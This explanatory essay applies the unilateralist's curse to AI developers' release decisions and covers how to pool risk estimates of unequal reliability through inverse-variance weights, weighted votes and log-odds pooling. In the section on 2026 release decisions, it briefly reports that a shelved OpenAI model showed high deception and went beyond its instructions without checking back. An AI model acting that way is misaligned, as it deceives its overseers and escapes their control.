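# Precision-weighted pooling of AI risk estimates that differ in reliability

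## The unilateralist's curse when every actor is equally reliable

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take harmful steps too often when any member can act alone and each relies on its own judgment of whether to act. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) sets out the problem and its standard model. In one example, twenty countries each have the means to cool the planet by spraying sulphate aerosols into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth judges that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, so the most optimistic country sets the policy for the whole world. This happens without any country being greedy or careless, because they disagree about whether to spray and only one needs to be in favour.

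AI developers are in much the same position. Several companies can each train or release a model whose failure would hurt everyone, and none needs the others' consent. Developers could take account of one another's risk estimates, but they would have to decide how much weight to give each one. This is easy in the standard model, which treats every actor as equally reliable. But a developer that tests for longer or understands its model better presumably judges the risk more accurately than its rivals, which makes it much less clear who should defer to whom.

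Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but points out that institutions often keep the curse in check without anyone having to reason about it. A chemist who is too optimistic about a molecule does little damage, because the molecule goes through a long series of drug trials before it reaches patients. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and future AI fits all three categories.

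Two decisions in 2026 show how companies make this choice in practice. In April Anthropic declined to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes this largely to the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, and adds that the company's own safety policy did not require the decision. Anthropic instead gave access to the partners listed in its *Claude Project Glasswing*, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems said the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions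 without checking back. Each company decided only about its own model, and neither decision bound anyone else. Between the two, on 3 September, OpenAI had broadly deployed GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability on the company's own scale. That release shows that Anthropic's restraint over cyber risk in April did not constrain OpenAI in September, though it does not prove that either company misjudged the risk, because OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards first.

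Real developers also have private interests. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes companies that fear falling behind if they slow down alone, in a business that has become enormously lucrative. In the model, every actor wants only what is best for everyone. The curse appears even under this generous assumption, and commercial pressure to release adds to the problem.

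### The model

The value of proceeding, V, is the true net benefit to everyone of taking the step. It falls as the risk of catastrophe rises, and the step is worth taking only if V is positive. Each of N actors has only an estimate of V, equal to V plus an error, and a high estimate amounts to an optimistic view of the risk. A naive actor takes the step whenever its own estimate is positive.

A risk estimate can be wrong because of noise or bias. If a developer repeated its whole risk assessment many times, starting afresh each time, the results would scatter, and this scatter is noise. Bias is the gap between the average of many such results and the true value. The noise variance is the average squared size of the random part of the error, and precision is one divided by the noise variance, so an actor with a noise variance of 0.5 has a precision of 2. The standard model has noise but no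 bias. The curse can therefore arise without any actor being biased towards optimism, although such a bias would make it worse.

In the paper's worked cases, the noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance 1, so about two thirds of errors lie between -1 and 1, and about 16% lie above 1. Some calculations also need a prior, which is what the actors believe about V before they see any estimate. The paper uses a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, so the actors initially consider the step as likely to be harmful as beneficial.

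Now let F(x) be the probability that an error falls below x. An actor holds back if its error is too small to lift its estimate above zero, that is, if the error is below -V. This happens with probability F(-V). Since the errors are independent, all N actors hold back with probability F(-V)^N, and the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 - F(-V)^N.

If a step is harmful, with V = -1, a single actor goes wrong only if its error exceeds 1, which has a probability of about 16%. The chance that at least one actor goes wrong is 29% with two actors and 40% with three. Bostrom and colleagues write that it passes 50% with four, but their formula gives 49.9% for four and 57.8% for five. So even if each of four well-meaning actors would get this decision right about five times out of six, at least one of them would take the harmful step about half the time. As N grows, the probability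 approaches 1, unless there is a limit to how large an error can be.

Nothing comparable happens on the other side of zero. If V is 1, five naive actors miss the opportunity only when all five are too gloomy at once, which happens about once in ten thousand cases. (The picture reverses when any one member can block a step, as with a veto in the UN Security Council. Then the most pessimistic member decides, and good steps fail too often.)

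The unilateralist's curse is compatible with Condorcet's jury theorem, though the two seem to conflict. The theorem holds that a large group's collective judgment tends towards the truth if its members are right more often than not and err independently. When anyone can act alone, however, the highest estimate determines whether someone acts, and that estimate gets worse as the group grows, even though the average improves.

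### Four remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which an actor in this position should become less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They discuss several ways to do this.

The most direct remedy is to share information. If the actors combine their evidence and act on the best joint estimate, the decision no longer depends on the most optimistic actor. The economist Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same prior and their conclusions are common knowledge among them. In practice, however, the actors may not know of each other, talking takes time, and the information may itself be dangerous. People also often disagree even after hearing all the same facts.

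A second remedy requires no communication. Each actor can raise its threshold, the level its own estimate must exceed before it acts alone. With the prior and noise above, the best common threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four.

Suppose for now that two developers, A and B, each have a noise variance of 1, and that A's estimate is 0.54. The prior is centred on zero and is as precise as the estimate, so A's best guess at V is halfway between them, at 0.27. That guess alone would favour going ahead, but A's decision makes a difference only if B holds back, since otherwise the step happens anyway. B holds back only if its own estimate is below 0.54, which is mild evidence that V is lower than A thought. Taking this into account lowers A's expectation from 0.27 to zero. At any lower estimate, A should expect to do harm in the cases where its choice matters, which is why the threshold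 is 0.54. Careful bidders at auctions bid below their own valuation for the same reason, since the winner is usually whoever overestimated the prize the most.

For a harmful step with V = -1, the higher threshold cuts the chance of a mistake from 29% to 12% with two actors, and from 50% to 9% with four. It also makes good steps less likely to go ahead. With two actors, the chance for a step with V = 1 falls from 97% to 90%. To do the calculation, each actor has to know the prior, the noise and the number of actors, and to trust that the others are applying the same rule. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this is often feasible for human beings.

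The remaining two remedies leave beliefs unchanged and change only who gets to act on them, which the paper summarizes as "comply in action, defy in thought." The actors could hold a majority vote and abide by the result, which stops one extreme estimate from deciding the matter. Or they could let one arbitrary member, such as the tallest, decide for everybody. The authors do not expect anyone to adopt this second rule, but it removes the curse because the tallest member is no more optimistic on average than anyone else.

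The following figures apply these rules to five actors, the group size in most of the paper's own charts, under the same assumptions.

| Rule for five actors | Chance that a harmful step (V = -1) goes ahead | Chance that a good step (V = 1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own positive estimate | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| One arbitrary member decides | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Each uses the best common threshold (about 1.13) | 8.0% | 94.9% |
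| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| All act on the average of the five estimates | 1.3% | 98.7% |

Pooling the estimates does best because it uses all the information. The majority vote comes close even though it uses only the sign of each estimate. Even the least sensible rule on the list removes nearly three quarters of the mistakes that naive actors make.

### Where equal reliability enters

So far every actor has had the same error distribution, which is why the formula can contain a single F raised to the power N. The remedies also depend on this assumption. Because no member judges better than the others, they can all use the same threshold, their votes can count equally, and any of them can make the decision.

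The assumption of equal reliability is most visible in the pooled estimate. The 2013 working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas) states in a note that the best joint estimate in its model is the average of the individual ones. This is correct for normal errors of equal variance, but when variances differ, the best estimate is a weighted average that gives more precise actors more weight. Another note, which does not mention unequal noise, acknowledges that real actors will probably have different priors, overlapping information and doubts about how many others there are, and that allowing for this would make the model far more complicated.

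The 2016 paper comes closest to the issue when it discusses who should have a vote. Its example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most officials with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so a vote among those able to leak would have kept them secret. That seems the wrong result, and one way to avoid it is to let more people vote. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the voters might include everyone affected by the decision, or everyone whose ability to judge it passes "some threshold of epistemic competence". They mention the second idea only as a topic for further discussion.

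A competence test is a small step towards accounting for reliability. It excludes people who fail but counts everyone who passes equally. Two developers could both pass easily even if one were four times as precise as the other.

Suppose A is more reliable than B, with a noise variance of 0.5 against B's 2. The prior for V is still normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the errors are still independent and unbiased. For a harmful step with V = -1, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 30%, against 29% when both had a variance of 1. But A makes the mistake 8% of the time and B 24% of the time, so if the taller of the two decides, it matters a great deal which one that is. A would also do better to ignore B's estimate than to give it the same weight as its own, because the simple average has a noise variance of 0.625.

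## How inverse-variance weighting combines unequal estimates

Even though B's estimate is four times as noisy as A's, A can do better than ignore it by averaging the two estimates with unequal weights that minimize the error of the result. Statisticians call this inverse-variance weighting and routinely use it to combine the published results of similar medical studies.

### Deriving the weights

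Write x_A and x_B for the two estimates, and σ_A² and σ_B² for their noise variances. Suppose the pooled estimate gives A a weight of w and gives B the rest:

w·x_A + (1 - w)·x_B

Each estimate equals V plus an error, and the weights add up to one, so the pooled estimate also equals V plus an error. This error is w times A's error plus (1 - w) times B's. Neither developer has a bias, so the pool has none either, whatever the value of w. The choice of w affects only the noise. Since the errors are independent, the product of the two averages out to zero, and the noise variance of the pool is simply

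w²σ_A² + (1 - w)²σ_B².

The squares in this expression are the reason why pooling helps at all. A developer with half the weight contributes only a quarter of its noise variance. To find the best w, take the derivative and set it to zero. This gives wσ_A² = (1 - w)σ_B², and therefore

w = σ_B² / (σ_A² + σ_B²).

This is the same as A's precision divided by the sum of both precisions. Qin, Liu and Li (2021), in *A selective review on calibration information from similar studies*, derive the weights by minimising the variance and also by maximum likelihood, which finds the true value that would make the two observed estimates most probable. Only the likelihood derivation assumes that errors follow a bell curve, so the weights are also the best ones for errors with other distributions, as long as the goal is a small average squared error.

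In the running example, w is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8, so A gets a weight of 0.8 and B gets 0.2. The noise variance of the pool is 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 2 = 0.4, which is lower than A's 0.5. A's precision is 2, B's is 0.5 and the pool's is their sum, 2.5. The precisions of independent estimates always add up under the best weights, so even a very rough estimate improves the pool a little, provided that it gets no more weight than its precision warrants.

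With more than two actors, each actor's weight is still its precision divided by the total precision, as *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013) shows for any number of independent, unbiased judges. The paper also cites a proof by Hartmann and Sprenger that, for normal errors, the same weights remain optimal when squared error is replaced by a loss that levels off, so that a huge error counts as hardly worse than a large one. Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026), in *Introducing the b-value*, review further optimality results for the two-estimate case, all of which require zero bias.

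The estimates must also be independent. If A and B ran the same tests on similar models, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and A would learn less from B's agreement than it seems. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that such dependence can seriously reduce the precision of the combined information.

The pooled estimate so far leaves out the prior. If this is normal with mean μ0 and precision p0, and actor i has estimate x_i and precision p_i, the best guess at V is

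(p0·μ0 + Σ p_i·x_i) / (p0 + Σ p_i),

where Σ stands for the sum over all actors. The prior enters the formula exactly as if it were one more actor, with an estimate of μ0. In the running example μ0 is 0 and p0 is 1, so the best guess is (2x_A + 0.5x_B) / 3.5. A still counts four times as much as B, but the prior counts twice as much as B, which may be a humbling thought for B.

### A disagreement between A and B

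Suppose that A's estimate is -0.5 and B's is 1.5. If each acted on its own estimate, A would hold back and B would go ahead, so the step would happen. It would also happen if they acted on the simple average, which is 0.5. The weighted pool is 0.8 × (-0.5) + 0.2 × 1.5 = -0.1, so they would hold back if they acted on it.

The recommendation is narrow. With the prior included, the best guess at V is -0.07, and there is still a 45% chance that the step would do good. The pooled estimate takes B's sign whenever A and B disagree about the sign and B's estimate is more than four times as far from zero as A's. If B's estimate had been 2.5, for example, the pooled estimate would have been 0.1 and A should have changed its mind.

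Since the prior in this example is centred on zero, it pulls the pooled estimate towards zero but cannot change its sign, so the two developers would make the same decision without it. A prior centred elsewhere can change the decision, and it then also matters which figures the developers share. Suppose the prior mean were 0.2. The estimates -0.5 and 1.5 would then give a best guess of -0.01, so the step should not go ahead. If each developer had already mixed the prior into its own figure before they pooled the figures by precision, the prior would count twice and the result would be 0.03, which would reverse the decision. To avoid this, the developers should share estimates based only on their own tests and include the prior once at the end.

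The weights also determine how much each developer should defer to the other. A and B start 2 apart. A moves from -0.5 to -0.1, a fifth of the distance, and B moves from 1.5 to -0.1, the remaining four fifths. In general, each actor moves towards the weighted average of the others by a fraction of the distance equal to one minus its own weight. Both developers therefore defer, but the less precise one defers more. They also end at the same number, which removes the curse.

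A should still move, though this may seem odd. In *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, Pilgrim and Becker (2024) make the general point that an expert's best weight on its own opinion is always below 1, because even a very inaccurate group has some information about the truth. They also cite experiments in which more accurate people gave less weight to others' opinions. That is the right direction, but it does not show that people get the amounts right.

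Averaged over the prior and the noise, pooling reverses the decision A would have made alone in about one case in twelve, and the decision B would have made alone in about one case in four.

A's weight of 0.8 would fall if more developers were included, even though its precision would still be 2. Four developers like B have a combined precision of 4 × 0.5 = 2, which equals A's, so A's weight in a pool with them would be one half and it should move halfway towards their average. With forty of them, its weight would be about 9%. A is far more reliable than any one of these developers, but it would be wrong to disregard them as a group unless they all make the same mistakes.

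### What each rule is worth

Lower noise variance is useful only because it leads to better decisions. Bostrom and colleagues compare rules by their expected payoff, where the payoff is V if the step goes ahead and zero otherwise, and they use an actor who knows V as the benchmark. They plot the expected payoff for each value of V. Averaging over the prior instead gives each rule a single number, which is easy to calculate when the errors are normal.

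Take any rule under which the step goes ahead if some unbiased estimate x is positive, and let s be the noise variance of that estimate. Before anyone sees it, x has a variance of 1 + s, where the 1 comes from the prior. Given x, the best guess at V is x / (1 + s). The rule therefore earns x / (1 + s) on average when x is positive and nothing otherwise. For a normal variable with mean zero, the positive part averages 0.399 times the standard deviation, which here is √(1 + s). The expected payoff is

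0.399 × √(1 + s) / (1 + s) = 0.399 / √(1 + s).

Someone who knew V would have s = 0 and gain 0.399 on average. Never taking the step yields zero, and always taking it also averages zero because the prior treats good and harmful steps as equally likely.

| Rule | Noise variance | Expected payoff | Chance that a harmful step (V = -1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge of V | 0 | 0.399 | 0% |
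| Weighted pool of A and B | 0.4 | 0.337 | 5.7% |
| A decides alone | 0.5 | 0.326 | 7.9% |
| Simple average of A and B | 0.625 | 0.313 | 10.3% |
| B decides alone | 2 | 0.230 | 24.0% |

All of these rules are safer than letting either developer go ahead on its own estimate, which would allow the harmful step 30% of the time. The differences among the top rules are fairly small, partly because they tend to disagree only when V is close to zero and not much is at stake.

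Pooling also helps much more when B decides than when A does. Consulting A raises the expected payoff of B's decision by 46%, while consulting B raises that of A's decision by less than 4%. A could therefore reasonably decide not to consult B if doing so is burdensome or risks leaking something dangerous, but it is much harder to see how B could justify not consulting A.

If A and B instead had equal weight, perhaps because nobody can agree on who is more reliable, the expected payoff would be 0.013 lower than with A deciding alone, whereas the correct weights would have raised it by 0.011.

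Whether equal weights do harm depends on how unequal the two actors are. The noise variance of the simple average is (σ_A² + σ_B²) / 4. Comparing this with A's own noise variance gives

(σ_A² + σ_B²) / 4 < σ_A², which is true exactly when σ_B² < 3σ_A².

So with two actors, a simple average is better than the more reliable actor's estimate alone only if the other actor's noise variance is less than three times as large. The same limit applies to payoffs, because the expected payoff always falls as noise variance rises. B's noise variance is 2, four times A's, so A does better using its own estimate than averaging the two equally. If B's noise variance were 1.4, A would do better with the equal average.

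This is consistent with the wisdom of crowds. As Pilgrim and Becker explain, the squared error of a group's average is mathematically guaranteed never to exceed the average squared error of its members. A and B satisfy this, because their noise variances average 1.25 and the variance of their simple average is half that. But the guarantee compares the group with a member picked at random. The group can still do worse than its best member, which is the relevant comparison if everyone knows who the best member is.

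In a larger group, a simple average can include noisier developers and still beat A alone. If A averages with m developers who are all equally noisy, the same calculation shows that the average beats A alone when each of them is less than m + 2 times as noisy as A. Two developers like B therefore produce a tie, and three produce a win. With four, the simple average yields 0.345, compared with 0.326 for A alone and 0.357 for the weighted pool. A simple average would then be a decent rule for a group that cannot agree on the weights.

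### When the developers only vote

Developers may be willing to vote yes or no on a step without revealing the estimate behind their vote. Majority voting did well in the standard model, where every actor was equally reliable. When actors differ in reliability, their votes should be weighted too.

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, consider people who have the same goal but differ in their ability to see which of two options serves it. One of their examples is a firm run by the heads of its production, marketing and personnel departments. The best rule for such a group is a weighted majority vote, in which each vote has a weight of

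log(p / (1 - p)),

where p is now a probability, namely the chance that the voter is right. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the same theorem, which Shapley had proved separately in 1979. He later learned that researchers in pattern recognition had known the mathematics for years.

The theorem assumes that the votes are independent, that the two options are equally likely to be right beforehand, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The proof starts with even odds that yes is right. If someone who is right 90% of the time votes yes, the odds rise to nine to one, because this person is nine times as likely to vote yes when yes is right as when it is wrong. A no vote from the same person divides the odds by nine. In general, each vote multiplies or divides the odds by p / (1 - p), where p is the probability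 that the voter is right. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each voter adds or subtracts log(p / (1 - p)), and yes is more likely to be right if the total is positive. Berend and Kontorovich (2013) prove the result by essentially this comparison in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*.

Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, describe the theorem as in effect a restatement of Bayes' theorem. They find it counterintuitive that a voter's weight depends only on that voter's own competence, not on the other voters. Similarly, an estimate's precision does not depend on the other estimates. The influence of a voter or an estimate, however, does depend on the others in the group, and can range from complete control to none.

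A voter who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, as *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) notes when it applies the theorem to votes on how to run decentralised organisations. A voter who is right less often gets a negative weight, so the group should count that voter's yes as evidence for no.

Shapley and Grofman give an example in which one expert rightly outvotes everybody else. Three people are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, which gives them weights of 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85. The best member has more weight than the other two together and therefore decides alone. A simple majority vote would be right only 67.3% of the time, against 70% for the expert. Now suppose the weakest member improves from 55% to 65%. Its weight rises to 0.62, the two weaker members can outvote the expert when they agree, and simple majority becomes the best rule, with an accuracy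 of 71.9%. (The weights here are natural logarithms. The paper prints smaller numbers, which it labels as natural logarithms but which are really to base 10. The base makes no difference to who wins.)

In another of their examples, two experts are right 90% of the time and three other people are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than one expert deciding alone. The weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. In effect, it lets the two experts decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't. As with B, the weaker voters are useful, even though giving them equal votes would do harm.

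It takes many weak voters to replace a strong one, though. Berend and Kontorovich show that the weighted vote is reliable only if the sum of (p - 1/2) times weight over all voters is large, where p is a voter's chance of being right. Someone who is right 90% of the time adds 0.88 to this sum, and someone who is right 60% of the time adds 0.04, so about 22 of the weaker voters add as much as one of the stronger. This equivalence is rough, because the sum determines the chance of error only up to constant factors.

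The theorem extends to more than two options. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) applies a version of it to language models answering the same question, and confirms that a plain majority vote is optimal if all the models are equally accurate.

For a dangerous step, the assumption that both mistakes are equally bad is the hardest to accept. Shapley and Grofman note that a group more reluctant to choose one option should require a special majority for it but leave the individual weights unchanged. In *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984), Nitzan and Paroush derive when the best rule is a simple majority, a single expert, a weighted vote or a vote with a higher bar. If wrongly going ahead were nine times as bad as wrongly holding back, yes should have to win by a margin of log 9, or about 2.2, which is the weight of one extra voter who is right 90% of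 the time.

Applying the theorem to A and B shows how much a vote leaves out. If everyone knows that V is either 1 or -1, with equal probability, A's estimate has the correct sign 92.1% of the time and B's 76.0% of the time, so their votes have weights of 2.46 and 1.15. If only these two vote, A always wins and B's vote has no effect. Two developers like B still cannot outvote A, because their weights add up to 2.31, but three can. The best possible vote among A and two Bs is therefore right 92.1% of the time, the same as A alone. If the same three developers pool their estimates, they are right 95.8% of the time.

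The difference arises because a vote doesn't show how strong the evidence behind it is. In this two-valued case, an estimate changes the log-odds that V is positive by twice the estimate times the actor's precision. An estimate of 0.1 from A adds only 0.4, and an estimate of 2 adds 8, but A's yes vote adds 2.46 in both cases. Suppose A's estimate is 0.1 and the two Bs each estimate -1. In a weighted vote, A prevails and the step goes ahead, even though A's estimate barely favours it. If the three pool their estimates instead, the result is about -0.27 and they hold back.

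## Pooling stated probabilities of catastrophe

Developers rarely publish an estimate of V. If they quantify the danger at all, they usually give a probability, such as a 2% chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. The weights from the previous section still apply to these figures, but whoever pools them first has to choose a scale for averaging and work out what each figure already includes.

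### From a stated risk to V

Let b be the benefit of the step, H the harm that a catastrophe would do, and p the probability of a catastrophe. Then

V = b - p·H,

which is positive as long as p is below b / H. If a catastrophe would do twenty times as much harm as the step does good, the highest acceptable risk is 5%.

Each developer could convert its risk into an estimate of V and pool the results as before. But the model assumes that errors have the same typical size at every value of V and are equally likely in either direction, which can't be true for small probabilities. If the true risk were 2% and a developer's errors had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, about a third of its estimates would be negative. The size of an error also matters more when the risk is small, since one percentage point makes little difference at 50% but turns 0.1% into 1.1%, which is eleven times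 as high.

It is more natural to think of someone misjudging a small risk by some factor than by a fixed amount, and log-odds turn factors into distances. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 - p)), which is -3.89 for 2%, -2.94 for 5% and -1.39 for 20%. Every number on this scale corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so no error can produce a negative risk.

In log-odds, A's noise variance of 0.5 means that A typically misjudges the odds by a factor of two, while B's variance of 2 means a factor of about four. If the true risk is 5%, about two thirds of A's estimates will fall between 2.5% and 9.6%, and about two thirds of B's between 1.3% and 17.8%.

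The running example still works if we replace V with the log-odds of the 5% limit minus the log-odds of the risk. This difference is positive when the risk is below the limit, and it has the same sign as the net benefit, though not necessarily the same value. The prior with mean 0 and variance 1 then means that, before any tests, the developers put the risk at about 5%, give or take a factor of 2.7 in the odds.

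### Averaging log-odds or averaging probabilities

Suppose A's tests give a risk of 2% and B's give 20%. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the average log-odds are 0.8 × (-3.89) + 0.2 × (-1.39) = -3.39, which corresponds to a risk of 3.3%. Averaging the probabilities instead, which statisticians call linear pooling, gives 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%. If the limit is 5%, the step goes ahead under log-odds pooling but not under linear pooling.

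The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends linear pooling. Its main argument is that averaging log-odds can produce inconsistent probabilities. Three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25%. Averaging the log-odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of only 97.5%. Averaging the probabilities gives each a third. One reader replied that the figures could simply be rescaled to add up to one. The author objected that the answer for one outcome would then depend on whether anyone had also asked about the others.

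The same problem arises when developers break a risk down into parts. Suppose A's 2% consists of 1% for misuse and 1% for loss of control, B's 20% consists of 1% for misuse and 19% for loss of control, and the two can't both happen. Pooling each part in log-odds and adding the results gives 2.9%, but pooling the totals gives 3.3%. Linear pooling gives 5.6% in both cases.

Linear pooling also limits the influence of any one source, as the post points out, because a probability cannot go below zero, whereas log-odds have no lower bound. If A says 2% and B, with a fifth of the weight, says one in a billion, the log-odds pool falls to 0.07% but the linear pool falls only to 1.6%. An absurdly optimistic developer could therefore get almost any step approved under log-odds pooling, which is a drawback in a remedy for the unilateralist's curse. However, linear pooling is easily swayed by pessimists.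 If A says 2%, B can push the linear pool over the 5% limit by saying anything above 17%, but would have to say more than 70% to do the same to the log-odds pool.

A reader of the post gave an example of how badly averaging probabilities can go wrong. Suppose nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in a hundred million, and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The average is about one in a hundred, which would make the ticket a very good investment.

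The case for averaging log-odds begins with the noise model. If errors are symmetric in log-odds, they are uneven in probabilities, because overestimating a small risk's odds fourfold adds more percentage points than underestimating them fourfold removes. When the true risk is 5%, B's estimates average 9.5%. The linear average of estimates from a hundred independent developers like B would therefore be close to 9.5%, while averaging their log-odds would give a risk close to 5%.

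Log-odds pooling also handles new evidence better. Suppose both developers learn of an incident that triples the odds of a catastrophe, moving A from 2% to 5.8% and B from 20% to 42.9%. The log-odds pool is then 9.2%, whether they update before or after pooling. The linear pool is 13.2% if they update first and 15.1% if they pool first, so a decision based on it could depend on the order.

One commenter on the post describes a simulation in which well-calibrated experts watch the same stream of evidence but stop at different random times. (Well-calibrated means that events to which they give 20% happen 20% of the time.) Averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, because the experts who watched longest usually knew the most and gave the most extreme probabilities. Two commenters also report that averaging log-odds does better on questions from the forecasting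 site Metaculus. Those reports are useful evidence about ordinary forecasting questions, but little evidence about a catastrophe that nobody has yet observed.

Much of this disagreement is about what the weights mean. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a case in which one expert is right, the others add nothing, and nobody knows which expert is which. The correct weights are then the probabilities that each expert is the right one, and linear pooling follows. Inverse-variance weights, such as A's 0.8, come from a model in which both A and B are somewhat wrong, so 0.8 is not the probability that A is right and B is wrong. In that model, the quantity to average is the one with symmetric noise, which here is the log-odds.

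The size of the disagreement is some evidence of which model fits. A's and B's log-odds differ by 2.5, and under the noise model a gap at least that large would occur in about one case in nine, so there is no strong reason to abandon it. If A had said 0.01% and B 50%, the gap would be 9.2, nearly six times the standard deviation of the difference, which ordinary noise would practically never produce. One of them would probably have made a mistake that the noise model leaves out, such as overlooking an entire way for the AI model to fail. Pooling the log-odds would give 0.06%, but if there is even a 20% chance that B is right, the risk is about 10%.

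### Why uncertainty about the risk raises it

The log-odds pool gives 3.3%, which is the middle of the range of risks that the developers still consider possible. Since V depends on p itself, the decision depends on how the average of p over that range compares with the limit. This average is higher than 3.3%.

To see why, suppose the log-odds were equally likely to lie one unit above or one unit below the pooled value. The risk would then be either 8.4% or 1.2%, and the average is 4.8%. The upward error adds 5.1 percentage points and the downward one removes only 2.1. (For risks above 50%, the effect runs the other way.)

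The pool of A and B has a noise variance of 0.4. Leaving the prior aside for now, the expected probability is 3.9%, so the step still passes. If both developers' noise variances were three times as large, the weights and the pooled estimate of 3.3% would not change, but the expected probability would rise to 5.3% and the step would fail. Log-odds pooling therefore requires the developers to know the absolute precision of their estimates as well as the relative precision. Linear pooling works with probabilities directly and needs no correction for noise variance, which is an advantage when nobody trusts the variances.

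### Counting the prior once

So far, each figure has come only from the developer's own tests. But anyone who honestly answers "How likely is a catastrophe?" will give an overall belief that already includes their prior. If people share a prior, a plain average of their answers gives it too much weight.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends averaging as a rule of thumb but gives an example where it fails. Two experts start at 50%, collect independent evidence and each arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence that favours "no" by three to one, so their combined evidence favours it by nine to one, and the right answer is 10%. If they had started at 10% instead and both arrived at 25%, each would have found evidence for "yes", and the right answer would be 50%. Averaging can't give either answer, because both experts state 25% in each case and the average of 25% and 25% is 25% on any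 scale.

The general rule follows from the formula in the previous section. Let μ0 and p0 be the mean and precision of the shared prior in log-odds, and let p_i be the precision of developer i's own tests. The developer's overall belief then has a precision of P_i = p0 + p_i. Write m_i for the centre of that belief, also in log-odds. The product P_i·m_i is the sum of the prior's contribution, p0·μ0, and that of the developer's own evidence. Adding these products for N developers counts the prior N times, so N - 1 copies have to come out again:

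pooled mean = (Σ P_i·m_i - (N - 1)·p0·μ0) / (Σ P_i - (N - 1)·p0).

Suppose A and B share a prior of 5% with a precision of 1, and each independently arrives at 2%. P_A is 3 and P_B is 1.5, so the pooled mean is

(3 × (-3.89) + 1.5 × (-3.89) + 2.94) / (4.5 - 1) = -4.16,

which corresponds to about 1.5%. This is below both stated figures, as it should be, because each developer has found its own reason to think the step safer than the prior suggested. Taken alone, A's tests must have indicated a risk of about 1.3% and B's about 0.3%. B's tests had to be the more reassuring because B trusts its own tests less, so only a striking result could have moved it from 5% all the way to 2%.

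The correction also matters when the developers disagree. If the original figures of 2% and 20% were overall beliefs with this prior inside them, the pooled risk would be 4.4% instead of 3.3%. B has again moved a long way on weak evidence, and its tests alone must have pointed to a risk of about 85%. After allowing for the remaining uncertainty, the expected probability is 4.9%, which leaves the step only just inside the limit. (The formula takes m_i to be the middle of each belief. A developer that reports its expected probability instead will state a slightly higher figure, 2.3% instead of 2% in A's case.)

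All this requires the evidence to be independent. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see a flip of it come up heads. Each correctly reports a probability of 2/3 that the coin has two heads. If both saw the same flip, the pooled answer is also 2/3, but if they saw different flips, it is 4/5. We cannot tell from the reports alone which answer is correct. Two developers who each report 2% after running the same public safety benchmark are closer to the case where both forecasters saw the same flip, so the pooled estimate should stay near 2%.

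The prior must also be shared, or at least known. *Ingroup Deference*, an essay on when to trust the consensus of one's own community, gives an example in which people have different priors. Half of a population, the sceptics, start with a probability of 1/3 for some event, and the other half, the enthusiasts, start with 1/2. One person does some research, which has an 80% chance of turning up nothing and a 10% chance each of justifying a rise or a fall of 1/6. She then reports 1/2. She may be a sceptic who found grounds for a rise or an enthusiast who found nothing, and the second is eight times as likely. A listener who knows only her figure should therefore raise his own probability by 1/54, while one who knows that she started as a sceptic should raise his by the full 1/6.

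If developers have different but known priors, each can subtract its own, and the group can then add one prior that everybody accepts. Choosing that prior is harder. The essay argues that people can learn from differences in information even when they have no agreed way to settle differences in priors. Precision weighting does not provide such a way. Even if A's tests are four times as precise as B's, that is no reason to prefer A's prior.

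### Noisy forecasts and uninformed ones

When stated probabilities include a prior, their scatter is a misleading guide to precision. In the noise model, an actor whose estimates vary a lot has low precision and deserves little weight, but among honest forecasters, such an actor often has high precision and deserves more weight.

Satopää and colleagues contrast two explanations of why forecasts differ. In the measurement-error model, everyone observes a true probability with noise, so averaging cancels the errors. In their own partial-information model, forecasters differ because each has seen a different part of the evidence, and each reports the correct probability given that part. A forecaster who knows nothing reports the prior every time, and one who knows everything always reports 0 or 1. In a second paper, *Partial Information Framework*, Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015) prove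 more generally that if one forecaster's information includes all of another's, the better informed forecaster's probabilities vary at least as much as the other's.

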